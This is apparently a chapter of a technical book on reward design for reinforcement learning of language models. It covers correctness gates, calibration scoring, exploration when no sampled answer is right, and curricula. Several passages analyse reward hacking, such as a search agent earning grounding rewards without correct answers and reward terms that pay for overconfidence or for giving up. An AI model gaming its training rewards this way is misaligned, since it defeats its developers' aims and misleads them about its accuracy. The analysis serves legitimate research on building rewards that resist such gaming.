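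$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of an episode, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. The agent therefore earns nothing extra by circling back to an earlier state, unlike in the bicycle example.

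A format bonus is not normally a potential-based reward. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, so all responses to a prompt start from the same state. Potential-based rewards would add the same total to each response, but a format bonus adds more to well-formed responses than to malformed ones. In effect, the bonus is a potential that is not subtracted when the response ends.

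A designer could make the format reward qualify by giving a point when the model opens the right tag and taking it back when the response ends. Under GRPO, which scores the whole response, this would have no effect because, without discounting, every response in the group would receive the same total from the format reward, which cancels out.

Potential-based shaping can matter only when the algorithm credits individual steps. Even then, if a policy gradient credits each step with the reward that follows it, shaping changes that reward by $-\Phi(s_t)$ whatever happens after $s_t$. Shaping therefore acts as a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. Wiewiora proves a related result in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for algorithms that learn Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward from each action. Such an algorithm makes the same updates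 with shaping as it would without shaping if its initial Q-values included the potential, so shaping gives it a better starting point.

### The search agent that scored higher and answered worse

The most detailed account of a correctness gate replacing a plain sum comes from Verma, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The training method, LoRA, adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. An early reward for correctness alone produced a plateau around step 2,000, below the published results of a smaller agent, Search-R1 3B. Verma then built a reward from five terms:

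$$R = F + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a A.$$

Here $F$ is the F1 score, which measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. $G$ measures grounding, the overlap between the answer and the retrieved passages. The other terms penalize the number of tool calls ($C$), repeated queries ($D$) and malformed calls ($A$).

At step 500, the agent matched the reference answer exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact match had fallen to 19.9%. At step 1,302, the run collapsed, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. After Verma doubled the limit, the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

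Verma explains the fall in accuracy as reward hacking. In this account, the agent earned the behavioural rewards whether or not its answer was right, so it learned to search a lot and look grounded without answering correctly. The claim that it searched a lot does not fit the reported figures. At step 1,000 the agent made only about one query per question, and about 88% of its answers counted as grounded. The reward also penalised extra searches. The agent may instead have learned to search once, copy something from the results and stop. That would avoid penalties, earn the grounding reward and fail on questions that need a second search.

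The gap between training score and accuracy could also have come from the main term, F1, which gives partial credit where exact match gives none. If the reference is "Ouagadougou", the answer "capital city Ouagadougou" has an F1 of 0.5 but fails the exact match. An agent that copied longer phrases from its sources could keep its F1 steady while exact match fell. Verma later found that this kind of imprecise extraction was the agent's most common failure on the Natural Questions benchmark. Plotting F1 separately on the held-out questions would show how much of the fall in exact match came from neglecting the answer.

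The 6.9-point fall in accuracy could be sampling noise if the evaluation was small. Verma's early checks used about 36 questions per dataset. If both accuracy figures came from checks of that size on six datasets, the fall would be about 1.7 standard errors, assuming independent samples. With 500 questions per dataset, it would be far outside sampling noise.

### The gate and its ablations

Verma replaced the plain sum with

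$$R = F + F\,\sigma(F)\,\big(w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a A\big), \qquad \sigma(F) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F}}.$$

The factor $F\,\sigma(F)$ has no learned parameters. It is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.17 at $F = 0.3$, 0.47 at $F = 0.7$ and 0.73 for a perfect answer. It is nearly linear over this range, so multiplying by $F$ alone would have much the same effect.

A worthless answer now earns 0 even if it looks well grounded. The gate also cancels penalties, so an agent that gets the answer completely wrong loses no points for 20 repeated searches. A perfect answer is still penalized for its searches, and it earns less than a worthless one if the penalties exceed the grounding reward by more than about 1.37 points.

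Verma tested the design by changing or removing one part at a time. Clip-Cov, in the third row, changes the training algorithm so that the policy doesn't settle on too narrow a range of outputs.

| Change to the gated version | State of the run | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| F1 only, no auxiliary terms | Stopped near step 600 | Collapsed, with excessive searching |
| Plain sum, no gate | Finished | Survived, but did worse and declined |
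| No Clip-Cov | Finished | Survived, but unstable and worse on multi-step questions |
| Constant in place of the gate | Finished | Worst of these first four |
| No grounding term | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Suggests that grounding matters |
| No cost term | Paused near step 250 | No conclusion |
| No redundancy term | Not yet run | None |

Training with the plain sum did not collapse in this set of runs, although it had collapsed twice before. Verma therefore credits the gate with improving learning rather than preventing collapse. The earlier collapses may have been partly due to the training algorithm, since the ablation presumably kept Clip-Cov.

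The version with a constant gate is hard to interpret because $F + c\,u$, with $c$ constant, is a plain sum with different weights. It did worse than the ordinary plain sum, which suggests that the weights mattered a great deal or that results varied widely between runs. This result does not support Verma's conclusion that the timing of the gate matters more than the strength of the penalties.

The collapse of the F1-only version is some evidence that auxiliary terms don't only do harm. Verma suggests that using several terms preserves some difference between rollouts when F1 alone no longer does. This explanation is consistent with how GRPO works, but with the gate it applies only where F1 is above zero.

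These findings come from one author working with small models, mostly in single runs. Verma estimates that, given the run-to-run variation measured in the project, establishing a difference of 5 percentage points would take 16 runs of each version. The final results are also uncertain, because two evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy.

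A separate comparison lists the gated agent at 61.1% on TriviaQA, above Search-R1 3B, and at 33.3% on Natural Questions, below it. An earlier chapter gives the same two figures for a run that used a rewritten description of the search tool, apparently before the gate existed. The comparison may therefore not measure the gate's effect.

### Why a smooth gate can help

A policy gradient never differentiates the reward, because it uses the reward only as a number inside the advantage. F1 is not even differentiable with respect to the weights, since it counts words in finished text. This contradicts Verma's argument that the gate has to be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, because a jump at the boundary between right and wrong would make the updates unstable.

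A smooth gate can still help, because it gives near-misses part of the auxiliary reward. Suppose four rollouts differ in F1 and grounding, and a grounded answer has an auxiliary score of 0.5. The table shows the GRPO advantages under a plain sum, a hard gate that opens only for a perfect answer, and Verma's smooth gate. Neither gate changes the F1 reward.

| Rollout | Plain sum | Hard gate | Smooth gate |
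|---|---|---|---|
| Half right, grounded | +1.41 | +1.00 | +1.25 |
| Half right, not grounded | 0 | +1.00 | +0.72 |
| Wrong, grounded | 0 | −1.00 | −0.98 |
| Wrong, not grounded | −1.41 | −1.00 | −0.98 |

The plain sum gives a grounded wrong answer the same reward as an ungrounded half-right one. Both gates correct this, but only the smooth gate rewards a grounded near-miss more than an ungrounded one. A stepped gate would also do so if one of its steps fell below a perfect answer. The five grades in *LexiHorizon* work this way, with a reward that jumps between levels. The gate needs to distinguish between the outputs that the policy actually produces.

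Auxiliary terms can still compete with the correctness reward even when only right answers earn them. When every rollout in a group is right, the correctness rewards are equal, so GRPO trains on the auxiliary terms alone. An agent rewarded for searching less could learn to do so on easy questions and, because it uses the same weights for every question, search too little on hard ones.

### When nothing is correct

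The main objection to gates is that they remove all signal when the policy never succeeds. In the earlier group of eight wrong answers, the policy could still learn the format from a plain sum, but a hard gate would make all eight rewards zero. When right answers are rare, most groups contain none, so most of the training data provides no signal under a hard gate.

Giving no reward is sometimes better than rewarding the easy terms alone. The half-billion-parameter model that trained on format alone lost nearly all its accuracy, and a gate would have blocked those updates. But if the policy needs the auxiliary skill before it can succeed, as with code that has to run, a gate withholds the reward when it would be most useful. Instead of stalling on the easy terms, the policy then faces a cold start, with too little reward to begin learning.

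Verma acknowledges this and warns that a gate fixes reward hacking but not a cold start. A troubleshooting table in the same book nevertheless recommends giving format reward only for correct answers when format reward rises and accuracy is at zero. If accuracy really is zero, that change leaves no reward, and the designer has to find another way to make correct answers more frequent.

For agents that operate websites, Verma recommends applying rewards for valid tool calls and penalties for unsafe or repeated actions to every rollout, but giving efficiency bonuses only after success or verified progress, such as a form that contains the correct values. Failed rollouts then still provide some signal, and the policy can't earn the efficiency bonus just by stopping early. It can still collect the reward for valid calls without finishing anything, so that reward has to stay small.

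It also matters which term gates the other. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* compares the additive reward $\beta f + a$, where $f$ is 1 for correct format and $a$ is the reward for correctness, with the gated form $f(\beta + a)$, in which correctness is rewarded only if the format is right. Accuracy improved more slowly with the gated form, because a formatting mistake removed the reward for a right answer. In mathematics the additive form was best or tied on every measure, and in code neither form was consistently better. The comparison used a single random seed. *The Confidence Dichotomy* avoids the problem by subtracting a fixed penalty for bad format and substituting a default value when the confidence can't be read, so a right answer still counts toward the reward.

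### Calibration has to score wrong answers

A designer should not put a calibration term behind a correctness gate. Suppose a right answer with confidence $q$ earns $1 + \big(1 - (1-q)^2\big)$ and a wrong answer earns nothing. If the model is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$p\,\big(2 - (1-q)^2\big),$$

which rises with $q$ for every $p$ above zero. The best confidence is always 1. A model that is right 20% of the time earns 0.27 by stating 20% and 0.40 by stating 100%. The gate has turned a reward for honesty into a reward for overconfidence, because confident mistakes cost nothing.

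If a gate gives the calibration reward only for right answers, no formula for that reward can make honest confidence uniquely optimal. According to Tan and colleagues, honest confidence is optimal only if the rewards for right and wrong answers have slopes of $(q-1)\,h(q)$ and $q\,h(q)$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and $h$ is some function of it. The gate makes the reward for wrong answers constant, so $h$ must be zero at every confidence above zero. The reward for right answers must then be constant too, so the stated confidence no longer affects the reward.

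The alternative is to score confidence on every answer and keep right answers ahead by a margin. The margin-separated reward in *The Confidence Dichotomy* does this:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\big(1 - (1-q)^2\big) & \text{if right,} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if wrong.} \end{cases}$$

The give-up policy earns 0, and every right answer earns at least 1. Setting the slope of the expected reward to zero gives the best confidence,

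$$q^* = \frac{\beta_1 p}{\beta_1 p + \beta_2 (1-p)},$$

which equals $p$ only if $\beta_1 = \beta_2$. If $\beta_2$ is twice $\beta_1$, a model that is right half the time does best by stating one third. With equal values, written $\beta$, the reward is the familiar sum of correctness and a Brier term, with $1 + \beta$ points for a right answer and a Brier weight of $\beta$. An honest attempt earns $p + \beta p^2$, so it beats giving up at any success rate above zero.

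*The Confidence Dichotomy* reports that calibration training reduced calibration error by up to 68% relative to the comparison methods in search agents built on three Qwen models. Agents trained with the margin-separated reward remained competitive in accuracy with agents rewarded for correctness alone.

Cruder confidence scores need the same check. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) aims to prevent answers that are "calibrated but wrong". It gives 1 point for a right answer, adds $\beta$ if the model was certain and right or uncertain and wrong, and subtracts $\beta$ otherwise. A model that gives up, answering wrong and reporting uncertainty, earns $\beta$. An uncertain right answer earns $1 - \beta$, so right answers always earn more than giving up only if $\beta$ is below 0.5. At $\beta = 1$, an attempt would beat giving up only when the model was right more than two thirds of the time.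 The paper also penalizes wrong answers on questions that the model originally always got right, which discourages giving up on those questions but not on harder ones.

The calibration term in *SEVA* adds $0.15q$ to the reward for a right answer and subtracts $0.10q$ for a wrong one, where $q$ is the policy's stated confidence. If the policy has probability $p$ of being right, the term's expected value is $q\,(0.25p - 0.10)$. The policy maximizes this term by stating full confidence when $p$ is above 40% and zero confidence when it is below, so the term does not reward it for reporting its actual chance of being right.

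A designer can still gate the other terms while leaving calibration outside, but a gated penalty lowers the value of a right answer. Suppose correctness and the Brier term both have weight 1, and a right answer requires tool calls that cost 0.2. Without a gate, every attempt pays the cost, so an honest attempt earns $p^2 - 0.2$ and loses to giving up when $p$ is below about 45%. With a gate, only right answers pay, and the attempt earns

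$$0.8p - p(1-p) = p\,(p - 0.2).$$

Giving up still earns more reward than trying when the chance of success is below 20%. Reducing the Brier weight to 0.8 removes that incentive, and so does replacing the tool-use penalty with a bonus for using fewer tools that is given only when the answer is correct.

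## Bringing correct answers within reach

A reward formula can only rank the outputs that the policy samples, so it cannot reinforce correct answers that never appear. The remedies in this section change the problems, the starting policy or the search so that the policy samples some correct answers.

### How often a group contains a right answer

If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$ and samples $G$ independent rollouts, the chance that at least one of them is right is

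$$1 - (1-p)^G.$$

| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |

Larger groups take proportionally more compute and don't raise the fraction of rollouts that are correct. At a 1% success rate, a group of 64 rollouts on one problem has a 47% chance of containing a correct answer. Splitting those rollouts evenly across eight equally hard problems produces an average of 0.62 groups with a correct answer.

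Many training problems are this hard for the models that train on them. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 problems from the MATH training set, about 15%. In *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a harder collection. Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem, and about 70% of the training steps contained no right answer. Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the other steps had an average reward of 0.48.

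A string of failures does not prove that success is impossible. A policy that solves a problem 31% of the time has a 5% chance of failing eight times in a row, and one that solves it only 2.3% of the time has about the same chance of failing 128 times in a row.

A short token limit can also put correct answers out of reach. In Verma's first run on a small arithmetic puzzle, a 256-token limit cut off every response before it reached an answer. In a later version with a 1,024-token limit, truncation fell to about 3% and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3.

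### Training with zero reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this problem with a task whose difficulty they could control. The model receives the edges of a star-shaped graph and has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. In the hard version, ten branches of ten nodes each leave the centre. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with five rollouts per problem and rewarded only the correct path. They excluded supervised examples to see what reinforcement learning could do alone.

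All four methods tested had a success rate of zero on the hard graphs. The first, Dr. GRPO, had no differences in reward to learn from.

The second, VinePPO, divides a response into steps and estimates how much each step helped. It restarts the policy several times from just before and just after each step, then subtracts the average reward before the step from the average after it. This is meant to give feedback throughout the response, but if no restart reaches the answer, both averages are zero and so is the difference.

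The third method, Rewarding Progress, makes the same comparison with restarts from a different policy, called the prover. Prakash and Buvanesh used provers that could often solve the hard graphs, so about half or more of the steps received a non-zero score. The policy still solved nothing, and its responses often degenerated into repeated characters. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect the provers were too unlike the policy. A step that helps a capable prover may be useless to a policy that can't continue from there.

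The fourth, best-of-N fine-tuning, trains the policy to get at least one of $N$ attempts right. Unlike GRPO, it produces an update even when every attempt fails, by making all of those attempts less likely. The model again drifted into repetition. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model prevented that, but success stayed at zero. Prakash and Buvanesh attribute the trouble to the weight on wrong answers, which they say grows as failures become more common. But under their printed formula, that weight stays between 7 and 8 for $N = 8$, whatever the failure rate. Pushing the policy away from wrong answers may fail because it doesn't show the policy which answers are right.

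All four methods solved a smaller version with three branches of three nodes, on which the untrained model already succeeded about 20% of the time. Broken code is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the large graphs.

Plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs when Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. Two other kinds of easy graph did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the edge list and never backtrack. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones. When they mixed all three easy kinds with the hard graphs in equal parts, the model learned to solve all four kinds, so a designer may not have to guess which easy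 problems are useful.

The hard graphs may have contributed less than the mixture implies. One prover trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes, yet it reached about 65% on the hard ones. It is unclear whether that figure counts single attempts or the best of four, but either way the skill transferred without training on the hard task.

The study covers one small model and one artificial task, in which the same procedure solves graphs of every size: follow a branch to its end, return, and try the next. Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the result extends to mathematics or code.

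### When easier problems get in the way

Adding easier mathematics problems to training can hold back progress on hard ones. Qu and colleagues collected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, then trained it on them with and without easier problems that it solved about 30% of the time. They also tried giving the model each hard problem both alone and with the opening of a written solution.

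| Training problems | Hard set, one attempt | Hard set, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| 256 hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| 256 hard, 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| 256 hard, about 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| 256 hard, with solution openings | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| 256 hard, with openings, about 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

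Adding easy problems raised the score on AIME, which is moderately difficult for this model, but lowered the score on the hard set. Someone who looked only at AIME would have concluded that the largest mixture was best. As with easy reward terms, a rising average hid the lack of progress on the hard part.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, the conflict between skills that share weights. Dilution may also contribute. With 1,000 easy problems, the hard ones make up only a fifth of the data, so they receive fewer rollouts if the runs have equal length. But the model trained with solution openings kept most of its gains at a similar dilution, so a shortage of rollouts can't be the whole explanation.

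The easy and hard graph problems can be solved by the same procedure, whereas two mathematical problems may need unrelated ideas. In an experiment with one hard and one easy problem, Qu and colleagues found that an unrelated easy problem slowed learning much more than a related one. The starting points also differ, since the untrained model could solve the mathematical problems rarely rather than never. It got 0.6% right on a fresh test, and training on these problems alone already worked fairly well.

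A curriculum presents the easier problems first. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) describes a model that initially completed about 2% of episodes on three sets of simulated robot tasks and 0.4% on a set of longer ones. Training began with the three sets and added further tasks once the model had started to succeed on them. The measured success rate determined the order, rather than a designer's idea of difficulty. A curriculum still needs some problems the model can sometimes solve. As *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) points out, if the model fails every problem in the pool, reordering them leaves every group as uniform as before.

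### Worked examples before and during training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example responses token by token, so it can teach responses that the model never samples. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, needed it for tasks such as translating "jump twice and turn left" into a sequence of actions. Reinforcement learning from scratch was unstable because very few of the many possible outputs were correct. Supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO did better than supervised fine-tuning alone in every test.

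Fu and Liu also compared an all-or-nothing reward with a finer one that gave credit for the right actions and the right structure. Averaged over three versions of one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.1% with the all-or-nothing reward and 83.9% with the finer one, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.5% and 80.8%. The finer reward made little difference once the model could often find a right answer.

Starting with supervised training can also do harm if the examples differ too much from how the model solves problems. When Qu and colleagues trained their model on human-written solutions to the hard problems, it solved only 2.0% of them in one attempt, compared with 13.6% after reinforcement learning alone. When they used examples in which the model had completed a human-written opening, it solved 5.1%. Reinforcement learning after supervised training worked virtually no better than reinforcement learning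 alone. Imitating solutions too closely makes a model repeat them and stop exploring. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) aims to reduce the mismatch between the examples and the model by combining expert solutions with the model's own reasoning before training starts.

Qu and colleagues' alternative, POPE, uses the human solution as a starting point instead of a text to imitate. For each hard problem, it searches for the shortest opening of that solution from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. The model then trains on an equal mixture of problems with and without these openings, and the updates reinforce only the text the model wrote. This resembles the brick-stacking experiment by Popov and colleagues, in which some episodes began with the brick already in the gripper.

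Surprisingly, the model also improves on problems without an opening. Qu and colleagues suggest that it often goes back over the given steps, and so learns to succeed from points it could reach unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or revisit anything in the opening. It then did better on problems with openings and worse on those without, as their explanation predicts. The method needs a written solution and a model capable enough to continue it.

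### Leaving out groups that are all right or all wrong

*DAPO* (2025) introduced a filter called dynamic sampling, which discards every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. In tests with Qwen2.5-32B, adding the filter as the last of several changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%.

The filter makes each batch more informative, but it doesn't make hard problems easier. With 16 rollouts per problem, a group passes the filter about 81% of the time when the policy's success rate is 10%, and 1.6% of the time when it is 0.1%. The easier problem enters the batch about 51 times as often. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises this bias towards problems of medium difficulty and proposes sampling more rollouts for problems where success is rare.

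*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling used more resources and did not improve accuracy. However, the filter it describes can remove the correct responses to a prompt and leave the inferior ones for comparison, whereas the filter in *DAPO* keeps or discards whole groups of responses. The paper may therefore have tested a different method.

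*DAPO* filters groups by correctness, so it discards a group of eight wrong answers even when five are well-formed and three are not. With a composite reward, a filter that checks whether total rewards differ would keep that group, and the policy would train on format alone. Filtering by correctness therefore removes the updates most likely to teach a policy to stop attempting the task.

The same filter would damage a calibration term because it removes the groups in which every answer is wrong, and the model learns from those groups to state low confidence on questions beyond its ability. A designer could keep those groups for the calibration term and drop the other auxiliary terms from them.

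### Partial credit for part of the task

If the main reward term gives partial credit, a policy's failed attempts can earn different rewards, and the policy can learn from those differences. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* on puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so that no model could have seen the solutions. Each program had to recognise certain patterns of coloured tape. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed every puzzle in the set, even with 128 attempts.

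Rewarding only programs that passed every test led to no progress. When the reward was the share of tests passed, it rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 fully correct. Partial credit alone may have stalled because a program that accepts every tape would presumably pass every test where accepting is correct.

Sun and colleagues then used partial credit as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, less than 1% of programs were fully correct, and then success rose abruptly to nearly 100%. Each step included 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.01% would have produced about one correct program every 13 steps, while 0.5% would have produced about four per step. A warm-up can therefore matter a lot even if it changes accuracy too little to see on a chart.

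*What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) also describes hard problems that remain unsolved for many steps and then suddenly become solved. The reward cannot be used to predict this change, since it is zero both for a problem the model is about to solve and for one it will never solve.

Outside programming, partial credit often needs a judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes 50 training steps on 1,758 MATH problems that the model had solved at most three times in eight. In one version, the reward came from a model that judged each step of the solution without the reference answer. In another, it came from checking the final answer. Training with the step reward improved the model, but less than training with the answer check. But the model had solved more than half of these problems at least once in eight attempts, so the comparison is little evidence about problems it never solved.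 A judge's score also needs the kind of ceiling discussed earlier, or a persuasive wrong answer may earn more than a right one.

### Entropy bonuses and the best of several attempts

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. An entropy bonus rewards that spread, to keep the policy from settling on one kind of answer too soon. The bonus is also an easy reward component, since a policy can maximise it by picking tokens uniformly at random, without attempting the problem.

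Qu and colleagues found that ordinary training eventually made about 6% of their hard problems solvable. Adding an entropy bonus brought no improvement, and entropy grew out of control early in training. Loosening the clipping rule so that rare tokens could gain probability faster had much the same result. In *DAPO*, however, a model that already solved many problems improved from 36% to 38% on AIME 2024 after a moderate loosening. Keeping a policy varied can preserve solutions it sometimes finds, but random variation is unlikely to produce a long chain of correct steps.

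Training on the best of several attempts runs into a similar limit. The chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, and its gradient is

$$k\,(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p.$$

For $k = 8$, the factor multiplying $\nabla p$ is 7.9 at a success rate of 0.1% and 0.06 at 50%. The objective therefore shifts effort from problems the policy often solves to those it rarely solves. But the policy still has to sample a correct answer to estimate $\nabla p$, and the objective doesn't help it do so. In the experiments by Qu and colleagues, larger $k$ made fewer hard problems solvable.

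In *Poly-EPO*, Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026) instead score whole sets of responses on both their accuracy as a group and the variety of their reasoning. They report that the model then solves more problems at least once in several attempts.

### Searching for new behaviour

In older work on robots and games, some rewards led away from the solution. A robot in a maze may have to move away from the exit to get around a wall, and a reward for closeness to the exit penalises that move. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley used their method, novelty search, which ignored the distance to the exit and selected robots that ended up in places where earlier robots had not. In a maze with misleading dead ends, it found the exit far more reliably than a search that rewarded closeness.

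Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues tested Go-Explore on two Atari games, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, in which a player has to act correctly for a long time before scoring. The algorithm keeps an archive of the states it has reached. It repeatedly returns to a promising one and explores from there, so it doesn't have to rediscover the route. If necessary, a second phase trains a policy to follow the best routes reliably, even when the game behaves unpredictably.

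On Montezuma's Revenge, the best earlier methods that reward curiosity averaged about 11,500 points. *Go-Explore* (2019) reports an average of 43,763 without special knowledge of the game and 666,474 with some. These versions could restore a saved state of the game directly. *First return, then explore* (2020, published in *Nature* in 2021) describes a version that instead learned to travel back to saved states. With knowledge of the game, it averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, above human performance on both.

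*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, lists novelty rewards, tree search and curricula among the parts of this work that researchers have adapted to language models. Returning to an earlier state is easy because the state is just the text so far, and solution openings make use of this. Recognising which states are promising or new is much harder. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) reports that selecting for novelty in a model's internal representations beats random sampling for most combinations of model and task, but calls measuring novelty at scale a central difficulty.

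Novelty search without an objective is a poor fit for text because a language model can produce new nonsense indefinitely. In a maze, a search for new places to end up eventually reaches the exit because the number of places is limited. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, saw unstable training when they rewarded novelty in every rollout, because the model could earn the bonus with "novel garbage". They give the novelty bonus only to correct answers, and so does *ExTra* (2026).

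This correctness gate prevents the hack, but the bonus can then help the model find further solutions only to problems it already solves sometimes. When every response in a group fails, *ExTra* uses a separate mechanism that generates new continuations from partial responses.

Punjwani and Goldblum found that adding a novelty bonus directly to the training reward did not help, even with the gate. Their method separates finding solutions from learning them, much as Go-Explore does. An explorer model trains with the novelty bonus, and a filter keeps the explorer's shortest correct solution to each problem. A second model learns from these solutions, then trains on correctness alone. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for Qwen3-1.7B.

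| Training | One attempt | At least one of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO, four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| DAPO with novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9% | 77.8% |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

The comparison with DAPO doesn't show how much of the gain comes from novelty, since learning from short, correct solutions could help by itself. But the improvement in the last column means that the model found right answers to problems on which all 64 of DAPO's attempts failed.

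### Varied wording and varied solutions

Suppose each problem in a set can be solved by exactly one of two methods, and each method solves half the problems. A policy that always uses the first method solves half the problems, whether it makes one attempt per problem or eight, even if it words each attempt differently. A policy that picks a method at random for each attempt is also right half the time, but in eight attempts it solves 99.6% of the problems at least once.

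The difference is just as large in training. The first policy's groups are all right or all wrong, so it learns nothing from them under GRPO. For the second policy, 99.2% of groups contain both right and wrong answers, so it can learn which method suits which problem.

In Punjwani and Goldblum's runs, adding the novelty bonus to DAPO increased the variety of words and the entropy, while accuracy fell slightly. With their own method, the second model's vocabulary became less varied from round to round, even as its solutions became more varied in strategy and more accurate. Distinct words and entropy are easy to measure, but a designer checking whether exploration is working should count the problems the model answers correctly at least once.

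### Which reward term to teach first

A designer can train on all the reward terms together or introduce them in stages. Direct comparisons of these two approaches for format and calibration rewards are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that training first on a partial-credit reward made the final reward reachable when neither reward worked alone. But their partial-credit reward measured part of the task, and a format or calibration reward may not.

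Teaching format first makes sense if the checker can't read the answers otherwise. Supervised training is the safer way to do it, because the examples can show complete solutions as well as tags. Verma uses it to make the model's attempts well-formed enough to grade. Reinforcement learning on format alone is riskier, and the half-billion-parameter model trained that way lost nearly all its accuracy.

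Removing the format reward afterwards has its own risk, because the same small model lost most of its formatting when trained on accuracy alone. Reducing its weight would keep some protection, but GRPO's normalisation cancels the reduction in groups where every answer is wrong. A smaller weight therefore works best with a filter that removes the format term from those groups.

For calibration, the earlier calculations suggest the opposite order, because an equal mix of correctness and Brier rewards slows learning when a model rarely succeeds and states low confidence. A designer could start with a Brier weight of zero and, once right answers are common, raise it to at most the weight on correctness.

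This schedule lets overconfidence develop first, because a correctness reward doesn't penalise it. The Brier term can correct it quickly if the model still varies its stated confidence. For a model that is right half the time and always claims certainty, the slope of the expected reward with respect to confidence is $2(0.5 - 1) = -1$ at full weight. That is as steep as the slope with respect to accuracy under a correctness reward alone. But if every rollout states the same confidence, GRPO has no lower value to reinforce.

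A fixed step number is a poor signal for changing the reward weights, because the time a model takes to find right answers is unpredictable. The share of groups that contain both right and wrong answers is a better signal. Like the robot curriculum, a schedule based on that share would add requirements only after the model had begun to succeed.
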